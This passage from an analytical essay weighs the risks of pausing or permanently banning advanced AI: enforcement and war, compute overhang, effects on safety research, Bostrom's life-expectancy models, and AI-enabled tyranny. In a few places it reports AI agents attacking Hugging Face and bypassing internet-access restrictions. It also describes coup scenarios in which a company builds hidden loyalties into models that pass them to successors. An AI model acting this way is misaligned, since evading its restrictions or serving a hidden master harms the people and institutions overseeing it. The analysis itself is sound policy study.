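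Under most treaties, diplomats can spend months on an accusation of cheating, but an overhang leaves them much less time. Plan A would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each government could quickly destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the deal. Forethought thinks a delay of a few days could be fatal, because the cheater might already have superintelligence or have copied its models to safety. It suggests, as a possible fix, that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible but remove the people who might recognise a false alarm.

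Forethought is more worried that the victim wouldn't strike at all. Destroying the data centres would not be enough, because the cheater could soon rebuild them. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, and would lose its own in return. By the late 2030s, both sides could lose most of their physical economies this way. A president who doubted the danger of AI, or who faced an election, might well prefer to race.

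Some supporters of a ban openly accept the risk of conflict. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban needs strict enforcement because some governments may be reckless enough to go ahead anyway. Astral Codex Ten quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Limited attacks of this kind have precedents, such as Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor, which did not start a wider war. But several of the countries most able to build advanced AI could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have.

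A short pause on training is less likely to cause this kind of conflict, because each side can verify that the other's largest data centres are idle and neither has to rely on those checks for decades. A longer treaty is more dangerous, partly because there is more time for something to go wrong, and partly because the overhang grows, which increases the reward for cheating.

Bostrom also suggests that a pause could lead to a recession and general pessimism, and that people might then see the world as a fight over a fixed amount of resources. The idea isn't absurd, since the Great Depression helped bring the Nazis to power, but most recessions don't have such results. A cap on chips, the remedy for overhang, would make this problem worse. Companies that can't train new models may keep building data centres to run the old ones, but a cap would stop that too.

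Campaigns can also radicalise people. Someone who believes that AI will soon kill everyone might think violence is justified, and one serious attack could make it much harder for legislators to agree on careful rules. Bostrom offers no evidence of how likely either outcome is. A recession or a few attacks would fall far short of a catastrophe, so they matter here mainly because they could make a war or an authoritarian government more likely.

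### What safety researchers could lose

Belrose's main objection in 2023 was that a pause would harm the alignment research it was meant to allow time for. In her view, people make complicated systems safe by testing them and fixing what goes wrong, which they can't do with systems that don't exist yet. A pause would have limited researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

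Her evidence is the years before 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on and so worked mostly on theory and toy problems. She thinks the results were of little use and sometimes misleading. Daniel Filan, another participant in the 2023 debate, replied that some of the early theory was right and even anticipated the direction of later work. Their exchange was largely about Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Astral Codex Ten's summary of the exchange credits the book with some useful theory but says most of its guesses about practical research now seem outdated.

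Belrose's argument is weaker against a pause that starts now. Researchers in 2026 have models that can break into companies' computers, and developers have plainly not aligned these models very well. They probably offer enough to study for a pause of several years, provided researchers can still use them. The argument still applies to a pause of decades, when researchers would know today's systems thoroughly but might be wrong about the next kind.

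Rules can also directly hinder safety work. In another story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an employee on a company's safety team suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. Her manager makes her work on a fault in its face recognition instead, because the regulator's rules, written before a recent breakthrough, require her to fix that first. Elsewhere in the post, a group that wants to study how models work inside can't get permission to use enough chips, while military contractors with old connections to the government can. These stories are invented, but the post cites a real parallel in American environmental law, which has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable ones.

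A ban on publishing AI research could also hinder safety work, because research that explains how models function can help people build stronger ones. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* asks whether the ban would cover such research. If it did, the field would slow down, and a secret laboratory close to superintelligence wouldn't learn about the latest safety methods. The defender of the ban answers that only some research would have to be secret, mostly on algorithms, model designs and hardware, and that secret research can work well. Many American scientists already do classified work, with their own colleagues and literature. Getting into the secret parts of AI safety might be about as hard as getting a job at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. That would exclude most foreigners, and probably many of the independent researchers who now find faults in companies'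 models.

### The danger of going without advanced AI

Even a pause that works perfectly leaves every other danger in place. In 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. But he saw a more than 50% chance that "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century if nobody ever built advanced AI. If an engineered disease didn't kill everyone first, he expected some mixture of economic stagnation, rising authoritarianism, falling birth rates and decaying institutions.

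The first percentage is for the destruction of the world, while the second also includes decline like Venezuela's, which is terrible but which a country can recover from. Alexander doesn't conclude that the world should hurry, and he thinks most of these problems would take a few generations to become critical.

His estimate is therefore a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a pause. A 50% chance over a century, spread evenly, is about 7% per decade. A ten-year pause would add at most that much risk, and only if advanced AI would otherwise have eliminated the risk immediately. Since he expects the trouble to come late in the century, the risk in the first decade should be much lower than 7%.

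*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that even the long-run estimate is far too high, using American nuclear power as an example. In 1973 the government expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. But the United States built almost no new nuclear power stations in the 45 years after 1978, because regulators kept adding requirements until new plants cost too much to build. Nuclear power has supplied about 20% of American electricity since the late 1980s. The economy still grew because other industries kept improving, although someone told in 1978 that construction would nearly stop might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state.

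AI Impacts likewise says that medicine, energy and space travel could keep advancing during a long halt to AI, and that the typical person would probably be much richer in a hundred years even without superintelligence. It cites Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within a century, or roughly 0.3% per decade. It adds that nobody knows whether stronger AI would do more to prevent such a pandemic or to cause one.

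Nuclear power is good evidence that a society can give up most of a promising technology without collapsing or becoming a police state. It is weaker evidence that giving up AI would be harmless. The United States could burn coal and gas instead, and even so, pollution from coal plants that reactors could have replaced probably killed a great many people. Most of the precedents that AI Impacts collects also cover only about 50 years. Alexander worries that several slow problems might need a solution that only advanced AI can provide, which nobody believed about nuclear power.

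Existing AI systems would also remain in use during a pause. Bostrom points out that people would still face the dangers these systems create, without the stronger AI that might have helped them cope. If today's models already help someone design a disease or attack a power grid, pausing work on better models would not remove that danger. Whether this should count against a pause depends on whether the next models would help defenders more than attackers.

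### Who pauses, and when

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, and the dangers on his list apply to them very unevenly.

In the first kind of pause, a developer that is ahead of its competitors spends some of its lead on extra safety work. This needs no regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up, so it can't easily become permanent or create much of an overhang. The pause is also short. Bostrom notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, and that a company that doesn't know how far ahead it is may be afraid to stop at all.

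A government moratorium can last longer, but it risks bad rules, military exemptions and AI development moving to other countries. Bostrom thinks officials who impose a moratorium for practical reasons are more likely to lift it than politicians who win office by making people hate the whole idea of superintelligence.

An international prohibition with good inspections deals better with displacement and secret military work, but it is also the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, since AI development could not continue in any country. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, because each year they may sincerely intend to let development resume, but not yet. He is more favourable to a limited deal in which the United States and China stop large training runs for a fixed period when dangerous systems are close, with inspectors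 checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

Timing matters for all three kinds. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a very capable system but before they put it to wide use, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and diminishing returns after that. Suppose a year-long pause for research would cut a 20% risk to 18% if it came early, but to 10% if it came at that stage. The right moment is hard to recognise, though, and a developer that waits too long may lose control of the system during testing.

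In 2026 two companies paused some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It also delayed its largest planned run of that type of training until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

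These pauses show that companies can stop valuable work quickly, without a law, when something specific has gone wrong. They resemble Bostrom's first kind of pause because the safety researchers already had the dangerous systems to work with. They are also mild evidence against the idea that competition makes voluntary pauses impossible.

We can learn very little from these short pauses about the dangers of a long one. If the stock of AI chips doubles every year, it grows by less than 3% in two weeks, so almost no overhang built up. Nobody had time to move a laboratory abroad, and no government had to decide whether a rival was cheating. The pauses also don't show that pausing makes AI much safer, since OpenAI had another incident within weeks of restarting its largest run. And the companies chose what to stop and when to restart, which no legislature would accept in a pause meant to protect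 the public.

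## Does defining disaster by one's own values settle the question?

A critic of a permanent AI ban could try to do without any evidence about police powers, overhangs or wars. The argument has three steps:

1. A catastrophe is the permanent loss of a desirable future.
2. A desirable future needs advanced AI, so a permanent halt to advanced AI would lose it.
3. Therefore a permanent ban is a catastrophe.

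If this works, it makes no difference how honestly officials enforce the ban or how content people are under it.

The idea goes back to the start of the field. When Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002, he included "crunches", in which human life continues but humanity can never become "posthuman", meaning roughly that people never get the much longer lives and greater abilities that advanced technology might give them. One of his examples was the misguided world government, mentioned earlier, that stops technological progress for good. In a 2013 paper, he likewise classed permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never reach "technological maturity". Cremer and Kemp explain this as the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. They also quote Bostrom acknowledging that, because of how he defined existential risks, failing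 to develop a technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster.

The argument uses "permanent" in two senses. A ban is permanent in law if it has no end date, but it deprives humanity of its future only if the halt lasts forever. Suppose a ban has a 10% chance of lasting forever and would otherwise end after a few decades. Even if a future without advanced AI were worth nothing, the ban would reduce the future's expected value by only about a tenth, far short of the "large fraction" that makes a loss existential. We need evidence about politics to find out whether the chance is 10% or 90%.

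### The mirror argument

Someone who values human life roughly as it is can use the same three steps to reach the opposite conclusion. On this view, a catastrophe is the permanent loss of a world that humans run and understand, where people are born, grow old and are succeeded by their children. Superintelligence would end that world even if it obeyed every instruction and cured every disease, so its arrival would be a catastrophe.

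One reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence pointed out that many people, religious or not, distrust attempts to escape human limits, and cite Icarus, Frankenstein or the Tower of Babel. They want humanity to survive, but they might find a world of superintelligence and biological immortality almost as repellent as the end of the world.

Both arguments are logically valid, and each has a true conclusion for people who share the values it assumes. But if both definitions are allowed, a permanent ban and the success of the technology it forbids are both catastrophes, so we still don't know what to do.

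The table compares three sets of values. The third is the set people might hold if they mostly want those now alive to have long and free lives.

| What matters most | Extinction | Lasting tyranny | Free world without advanced AI | Good world with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The greatest possible future | Disaster | Disaster | Disaster | Good |
| Human life roughly as it is | Disaster | Disaster | Good | Disaster |
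| Long, free lives for people now alive | Disaster | Disaster | Acceptable, but a big missed benefit | Good |

All three agree about extinction and tyranny. They disagree about the two outcomes in which people are free and have not been killed, and the argument by definition concerns only those two.

### What a definition leaves out

A definition of disaster determines which outcomes count as one. The chance of disaster under a policy is then the sum of the chances of those outcomes if governments adopt the policy. We can't work out these chances, or how a ban would change them, from any definition.

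Some invented figures show how the two parts combine.

| Outcome | Chance without a ban | Chance with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 4% |
| Lasting tyranny | 5% | 8% |
| Free world that never gets advanced AI | 5% | 68% |
| Good world with advanced AI | 80% | 20% |

The 20% at the bottom allows for a later generation that repeals the ban and builds the technology safely. For someone who wants the greatest possible future, the chance of disaster is 20% without the ban and 80% with it. For someone who wants human life to stay as it is, the chance is 95% without the ban and 32% with it. Arguing about surveillance might not bring these people any closer, because nearly all of their disagreement comes from the bottom two rows.

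For people who mainly want long, free lives for those now alive, the chance of what they would call disaster is 15% without the ban and 12% with it. The ban is slightly better for them, but it would be worse if it raised the chance of tyranny to 12% instead of 8%. The evidence about enforcement therefore matters most to people who would accept either a free world without advanced AI or a good world with it. I would guess this includes many voters and legislators, though nobody has counted them.

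Even people who regard stagnation as a disaster have to consider the probabilities. If they thought extinction was 85% likely without a ban, and still put the chance of disaster under a ban at 80%, they should prefer the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to this position. Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

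### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom has weighed speed against safety under two sets of values, with very different results. The *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. The *impersonal view* also counts the good of people whose existence depends on our choice.

His 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person about 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, then building it raises life expectancy when

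(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest worthwhile risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

In 2003 Bostrom considered the impersonal view and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. He estimated that humanity loses the chance to create more than ten trillion lives for every second it delays settling the surrounding galaxies, but galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would use up 1% of that time, so it would be worth accepting to make an existential catastrophe one percentage point less likely.

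Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view would have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age first. These results therefore don't show that he changed his mind between 2003 and 2026.

The 2026 paper also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now, and *m*₁ the yearly death rate after a successful launch. The delay that gives people now alive the longest expected lives is

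(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no delay at all if this is negative. People should stop waiting when another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than they would lose by dying in the meantime.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year. The first three rows of the table use Bostrom's formula, with different numbers of years left to live. The last two rows apply the same decline in risk to the impersonal view, for a future that could last a billion years.

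| Whose good counts | Best delay | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People with 10 years left on average | 4 months | 48% |
| People with 40 years left | 9 years | 19% |
| People with 70 years left | 14 years | 11% |
| Everyone who might ever live, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 38 years | 0.9% |
| Everyone who might ever live, with no other dangers | About 170 years | About 1 in 100 million |

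Every row assumes the same facts about AI. If the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, waiting 38 years would be much too slow for most people now alive but roughly right for humanity as a whole. An old person and a young one who both hold the person-affecting view can also disagree about the right delay.

The two views differ just as sharply over how much it matters whether a halt is temporary. After a pause of 150 years, everyone alive today would almost certainly be dead, so on the person-affecting view it is about as bad as a permanent ban. On the impersonal view, the same pause does almost no harm, while a permanent ban could eliminate nearly all the value of the future. Someone who objects to a ban because it would deprive humanity of a vast future therefore has little reason to object to a long pause, unless the pause is likely to become permanent.

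### Objections to the 2026 calculation

Bostrom's paper attracted a lot of criticism, much of it about the choice of a person-affecting view. One critic compared this view to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing other people to avoid it. The critic argued that existing people do care about humanity's future, and that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead. A defender of the paper answered that most people put their family and friends first, have fewer and fewer children, and prefer cheap fuel to a stable climate.

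Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it might be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He also thinks that governments behave more as if they were looking after their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everybody who might ever live. He is probably right about government budgets, but the critic made the good point in reply that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there aren't any.

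A mild concern for later generations barely changes Bostrom's conclusion, but a very strong one overturns it. Suppose that people value the survival of later generations as much as *w* extra years of their own lives, and that humanity is sure to survive without superintelligence. Building it is then worthwhile when (1 − *x*)(1,400 + *w*) > 40 + *w*. The highest acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 91% if *w* is 100 years, but to 12% if *w* is 10,000 years.

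Another objection concerns fairness. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A critic pointed out that the simple model would then justify killing 97% of people, chosen at random, so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance of killing everybody is worse, because the surviving 3% could rebuild.

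Bostrom answered that the model shows when superintelligence would raise life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis would be highly misleading. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave people with extremely unequal lives. These replies are reasonable, but in making them Bostrom concedes that a gain in life expectancy doesn't make a policy acceptable.

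The simple model also has only three possible results: people live as they do now, live much longer, or die. Several readers thought it left out the worst danger, that whoever controlled the AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If half of all failures led to 1,400 years of misery, each year as bad as a year of good life is good, the highest acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97% to about 65%.

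Someone might object that people would gain little from such long lives because a life is complete after about 70 years. Bostrom accepts that this view would justify much longer delays, mainly because young people would have more to lose from a failed launch than to gain from a successful one. But he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

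His more elaborate models also allow for people who value an extra year less when they already expect many, or who care less about the distant future. These changes usually lengthen the best delay, but rarely by much.

Another reader asked why the paper treats superintelligence as the main way to avoid dying of old age, when medicine might get there without it. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make longer delays worthwhile. For example, he says, if people expected the rate of age-related decline to drop by 90% within five years, they might wait 50 years for superintelligence, with fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would cause today. So the case for haste on the person-affecting view depends partly on how much medical research could achieve during a pause.

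Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He is right, since the paper leaves out the impersonal view and most of the ways a government could misuse a ban. Critics doubted that readers would remember his warning, because phrases like the comparison with surgery for a fatal disease are easier to repeat than the paper's assumptions.

### Does the usual definition favour one ideal?

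Cremer and Kemp argue that the standard definition of existential catastrophe contains a controversial idea of a good future. They call this idea the techno-utopian approach and trace it to three beliefs: that people should be free to transform themselves into something more than human, that more happy lives are always better no matter who lives them, and that the distant future matters more than almost anything else. On these beliefs, a nuclear war that kills everyone soon and a billion years of fair, sustainable life on Earth without major new technology are both existential catastrophes. They think most people would find this very strange.

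They argue that a small group with unusual values shouldn't build those values into a risk assessment for the whole species, though they say explicitly that a view's popularity doesn't show whether it is true. They also argue that the definition creates a dilemma. Under it, humanity must either develop dangerous technologies, which might then need worldwide surveillance, or stop developing them and suffer an existential catastrophe by definition. Someone who doesn't consider stopping a catastrophe can avoid this dilemma.

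A vaguer definition doesn't fully solve the problem. Ord's definition refers to humanity's "potential" without listing what that includes. He hopes that people will first make themselves safe and then work out together what they want from the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell which events threaten our potential until we know what it is. Some threats, such as an asteroid strike, would be bad under almost any account of our potential. But Ord also treats the permanent loss of agriculture and cities as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp say that people who mainly value freedom, virtue or equality might disagree.

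Arepo makes a similar complaint. Under the usual definition, a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies has suffered an existential catastrophe, although nobody in it would notice. If everyone came to believe that creating extra happy people has no value, and so never settled other planets, that change of opinion would also be an existential catastrophe. Arepo strongly favours the view that more happy lives are better, but still thinks this terminology biases the discussion, so one can make the complaint without rejecting Bostrom's values.

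The definition can also exclude things that people care about. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the definition of existential risk excludes genocide, because genocide destroys one people rather than all of humanity. But Bostrom says that calling a risk "endurable" does not make it acceptable, and he classes genocide as terminal for its victims. The label is harmless as long as nobody uses it to rank what matters.

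But Bostrom did turn it into something close to a ranking. His rule of thumb, *maxipok*, is that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If permanent stagnation counts as such a catastrophe, a free, peaceful world without advanced AI scores zero, the same as extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, argues against relying on maxipok even for people who give the long-term future overwhelming importance, because many other ways of improving the future could have as much expected value. Anyone who thinks a free world without advanced AI is worth even a tenth of the best future has a simpler reason to reject the rule here, because it gives that world no value.

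### Can a catastrophe be a matter of opinion?

A *value-relative definition* classes an outcome as a disaster only according to some set of values. Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined existential catastrophe as the loss of most expected value, and some readers disliked the definition because it was value-relative. One pointed out that extinction is a fact whatever anyone thinks of it, whereas value is "all in the eye of the beholder". A devout Christian might consider proof that Christianity was false an existential catastrophe. Another reader noted that a new world war might seem good to people who expect it to bring the Rapture, when they believe Christ will take them to heaven.

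The reply on behalf of Cotton-Barratt and Ord was that they had made value subjective on purpose. Their definition uses objective probabilities, which we can picture as the estimates of a well-informed outsider, and lets readers judge the value of each outcome by their own moral framework. One participant thought this was workable, because people with different values can still discuss expected value clearly if each explains what they care about.

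This account of the word seems right to me, and it also explains why the argument by definition fails to persuade. If catastrophe is relative to values, then "a permanent ban would be a catastrophe" is incomplete until the speaker adds "on my values". A listener with other values can then agree with the statement and still vote for the ban. If we use the extinction definition to avoid this, a permanent ban isn't a catastrophe in itself, and critics have to show that it would make extinction more likely.

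### Counting only what nearly everyone rejects

People could agree on which futures to avoid without agreeing on an ideal one. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with the dystopias that are bad under most theories of value, and separating the study of extinction from the question of what makes a society good. Using only those dystopias would leave just the extinction and lasting tyranny columns in the table of values above. The debate would then be mostly about facts, such as whether inspections lead to police states and whether a ban would stop a dangerous project.

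Not everyone considers even human extinction a disaster. Bostrom admits that he assumes being alive is not worse than never existing, an assumption the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer rejected. A small movement hopes that humanity will choose to stop having children and die out. These views are rare enough that a legislature can reasonably set them aside.

It is harder to agree on what counts as tyranny. Nearly everyone rejects a regime with labour camps and secret police, but people disagree about a popular government that forbids certain research forever and punishes a few scientists who continue. Ord worries about a dystopia that its own inhabitants want, in which an ideology has led people to renounce technological progress completely. A supporter of the ban might call the same society a democracy that chose wisely. An uncontroversial list of disasters would have to define tyranny by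 how people live and whether they can remove their rulers, not by whether they have advanced AI.

Leaving out the disputed outcomes is not neutral, either. People who want the greatest possible future will object that ignoring its loss helps the case for a ban, while those who want human life to stay as it is will object that ignoring the end of that way of life helps the case against one. A person dying of a disease that advanced AI might cure will also object that the method doesn't count a missed cure. The method works well for deciding which dangers deserve everyone's attention. But if two policies carry about the same risk of extinction and tyranny, people have to use the disputed values to choose between them.

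### Who may decide?

Even when people disagree about values, somebody has to decide whether to pass a ban, and not passing one is also a decision. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to decide, through discussion in assemblies as well as voting. They cite research suggesting that diverse groups solve problems better than groups of similar experts, and expect voters to reject plans that would sacrifice many living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia.

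Letting living citizens decide is a sensible check on a small group with unusual values, but it doesn't remove the problem. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that critics find the public too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If the critics are right, voters might also ban AI systems that would have saved lives. And on the impersonal view, the people with the most at stake don't exist yet, so they can't vote. Leaving the decision to living citizens is therefore closer to the person-affecting view than it looks, unless those citizens care a lot about the distant future.

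Philosophers have also tried to combine moral views directly. One method weights each view by how likely it is to be true, then adds up how good each option is on all of them. Cremer and Kemp note that the impersonal view tends to determine the result however little weight it gets, because it counts so many possible people. Bostrom mentions another approach, a "moral parliament" in which delegates for each view bargain with one another. Delegates for the impersonal view might accept a long pause if the others helped ensure that it ended. Delegates for the person-affecting view would want a short pause, and those who wanted human life to stay as it is would want a permanent one. Nobody has worked out what such a parliament would agree to do about AI.

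National votes raise a further difficulty because either choice also affects people who don't vote. If Americans let a company build superintelligence and it kills everyone, people in Kenya die without having had a say. If the United States and China enforce a worldwide halt, Kenyans may lose treatments they would gladly have taken a risk to get. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch. These people have little influence over a company's board or a two-member Executive Council.

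A majority that bans superintelligence today doesn't have to be right about the value of a world without it, as long as later majorities can repeal the ban. That makes the ban easier to defend to people with other values, though not to those who would die while it was in force. This argument assumes that the officials enforcing the ban will still answer to voters when a later majority wants to repeal it.

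## How do the risks of restricting compare with the risks of not restricting?

A later majority can repeal an AI ban only if it still controls the government. But voters could also lose that control without a ban, because advanced AI would be very useful to a tyrant. A fair comparison would therefore include the risk of tyranny both with and without restrictions.

### How AI could keep a tyrant in power

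Dictators depend on informers as well as on soldiers and officials. By 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers, together roughly one for every 60 citizens. The regime still collapsed within weeks once its guards and officials stopped defending it. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that current autocracies are limited by "the need to have humans carry out their orders" (quoted by Mike Magee on The Health Care Blog).

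The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four technologies that, according to the same essay, autocrats could use against their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance by AI, propaganda personalised over years, and AI systems that advise rulers on strategy. The article reports that the CEO's main worry about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises his warning that governments of every kind will have this technology.

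Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a takeover might happen. It assumes AI that can outperform the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and strategy, and can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. AI was far less capable than this when the paper came out. In one scenario, a government rushes to buy military robots during a crisis. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so some carry out an illegal order. In another, the head of an AI company tells its AI staff to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. Each model then builds the same loyalty into its successor, and the armed forces eventually buy one.

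A coup can succeed with a few battalions if they keep the rest of the army from intervening, so the plotters would not need to control every military robot. Afterwards, strikes would achieve little because AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could replace even close allies. This would remove most of the weaknesses that usually bring regimes down. If the coup happened in the country with the most advanced AI, Forethought thinks the new ruler might be able to take control of the rest of the world and perhaps stay in power indefinitely.

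Some people think the number of plotters needed is already falling. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post named after an Anthropic model that is very good at hacking, argues that such models let a smaller group disrupt a country at a critical moment. That seems right about disruption, but a group that can shut down a power grid still needs people to govern the country afterwards, at least until AI can do that too.

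Democracy may also erode more slowly, without a coup. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies emerged and finds that rulers often shared power because they needed something from their subjects. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments wanted large armies. Industrial economies also needed educated workers. If machines do the fighting and the work, elites may come to see elections as a burden with no benefit. Von Knebel compares this to the Gulf states, where oil pays for the government and rulers provide services without giving up power.

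The historical evidence for this theory is thin, as von Knebel acknowledges, because modern democracy is young and there are few cases to compare. There are also counterexamples, such as Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948 and has held free elections ever since. But Costa Rica's government still depends on its citizens' work and taxes, and no democracy has yet had to survive under a government that needs neither soldiers nor workers.

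### Does surveillance by AI really work?

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and that its use for this purpose is not confined to autocracies. Police departments across the United States have used systems designed to predict crime. A government with AI surveillance tools needs fewer informers, but it may still not know whom to arrest.

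*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), argues that better AI cannot solve this problem. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats to the regime. It will probably catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can ignore the alerts, which makes the system useless, or follow them up and anger thousands of loyal citizens. A system that required stronger evidence before flagging someone would flag fewer innocent people but miss more real opponents. Opponents also learn to leave their phones at home and talk in code.

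China's pandemic health codes show both the power of such systems and their limits. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anger at arbitrary restrictions grew, and after protests in many cities that November, the government abruptly dropped most of the rules. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women without headscarves, but many women kept defying the law.

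This is good evidence that current surveillance is less reliable than its sellers claim, but it is less reassuring about a regime with much better AI. A second, independent check with the same accuracy would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100, and an AI system could do it without the human reviewers who now slow the process. Two systems trained on the same bad data would make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. A sufficiently brutal government may also not care much about punishing innocent people.

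The example of Iran also supports the other side in one respect. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived the huge uprising of January 2026 through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. It needed men who were willing to shoot, and it brought in foreign militias. Armed robots would let a regime use such violence without having to recruit anyone willing to carry it out.

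Contrary to Forethought, *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Secret police can threaten or torture people, but these methods don't work on an AI system that breaks the law, and automation would leave the regime with many unemployed and resentful citizens. The first point depends on AI being hard to control, which would be a problem for everyone, because an AI system that defies a dictator might also defy a democracy.

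### What remains if researchers solve misalignment

Bengio argues that even if someone worked out how to control superintelligence, there would still be no institutions to stop people from using it to destroy democracy or set up an autocratic world government. But he adds that if everyone could reliably agree not to run dangerous experiments, the world could manage without a solution to the control problem.

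The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, develop this into an argument against speeding up. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) they mean AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They criticise the view that a country, usually the United States, should hurry to build AGI first because the winner could dominate everyone else. They list five catastrophic risks:

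1. Misaligned AI takes over.
2. People who control obedient AI use it to dominate the world.
3. A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
4. Rapid changes weaken one part of society after another until the whole system collapses.
5. Competition leads people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, until humans no longer have any real control.

Solving misalignment removes only the first. If each risk independently had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 14%, and removing the first risk would reduce it only to about 11%. But the risks may not be independent. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that learning that misaligned takeover is unrealistic might make deliberate misuse more likely, which makes sense because a dictator would prefer an army that reliably obeys.

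The other four risks need political and social remedies, such as laws and treaties, which take more time than a race allows. These risks would remain even if the first AGI turned out well, because somebody could misuse a later system after the government or the technology had changed.

People who favour racing usually see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs of 3 each if neither races, 2 each if both do, and, if only one races, 4 for that country and 0 for the other. They lower the payoff when both race to 1 because of the risks above. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. A country then gains nothing by racing against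 a rival that holds back, but still does better by racing against one that races (1 instead of 0). They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that deterrence or a verified agreement could dissuade it.

The numbers rank the outcomes but don't measure the differences between them. The doubts about the winner's advantage also weaken some of the fears in this section. If a lead of a few months isn't enough to dominate the world, one country's dictator is also less likely to be able to use AI to establish a global tyranny. A government can also refuse to race without banning anything. The paper is a strong argument for slowing down together but a much weaker one for a permanent ban.

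### A simple comparison

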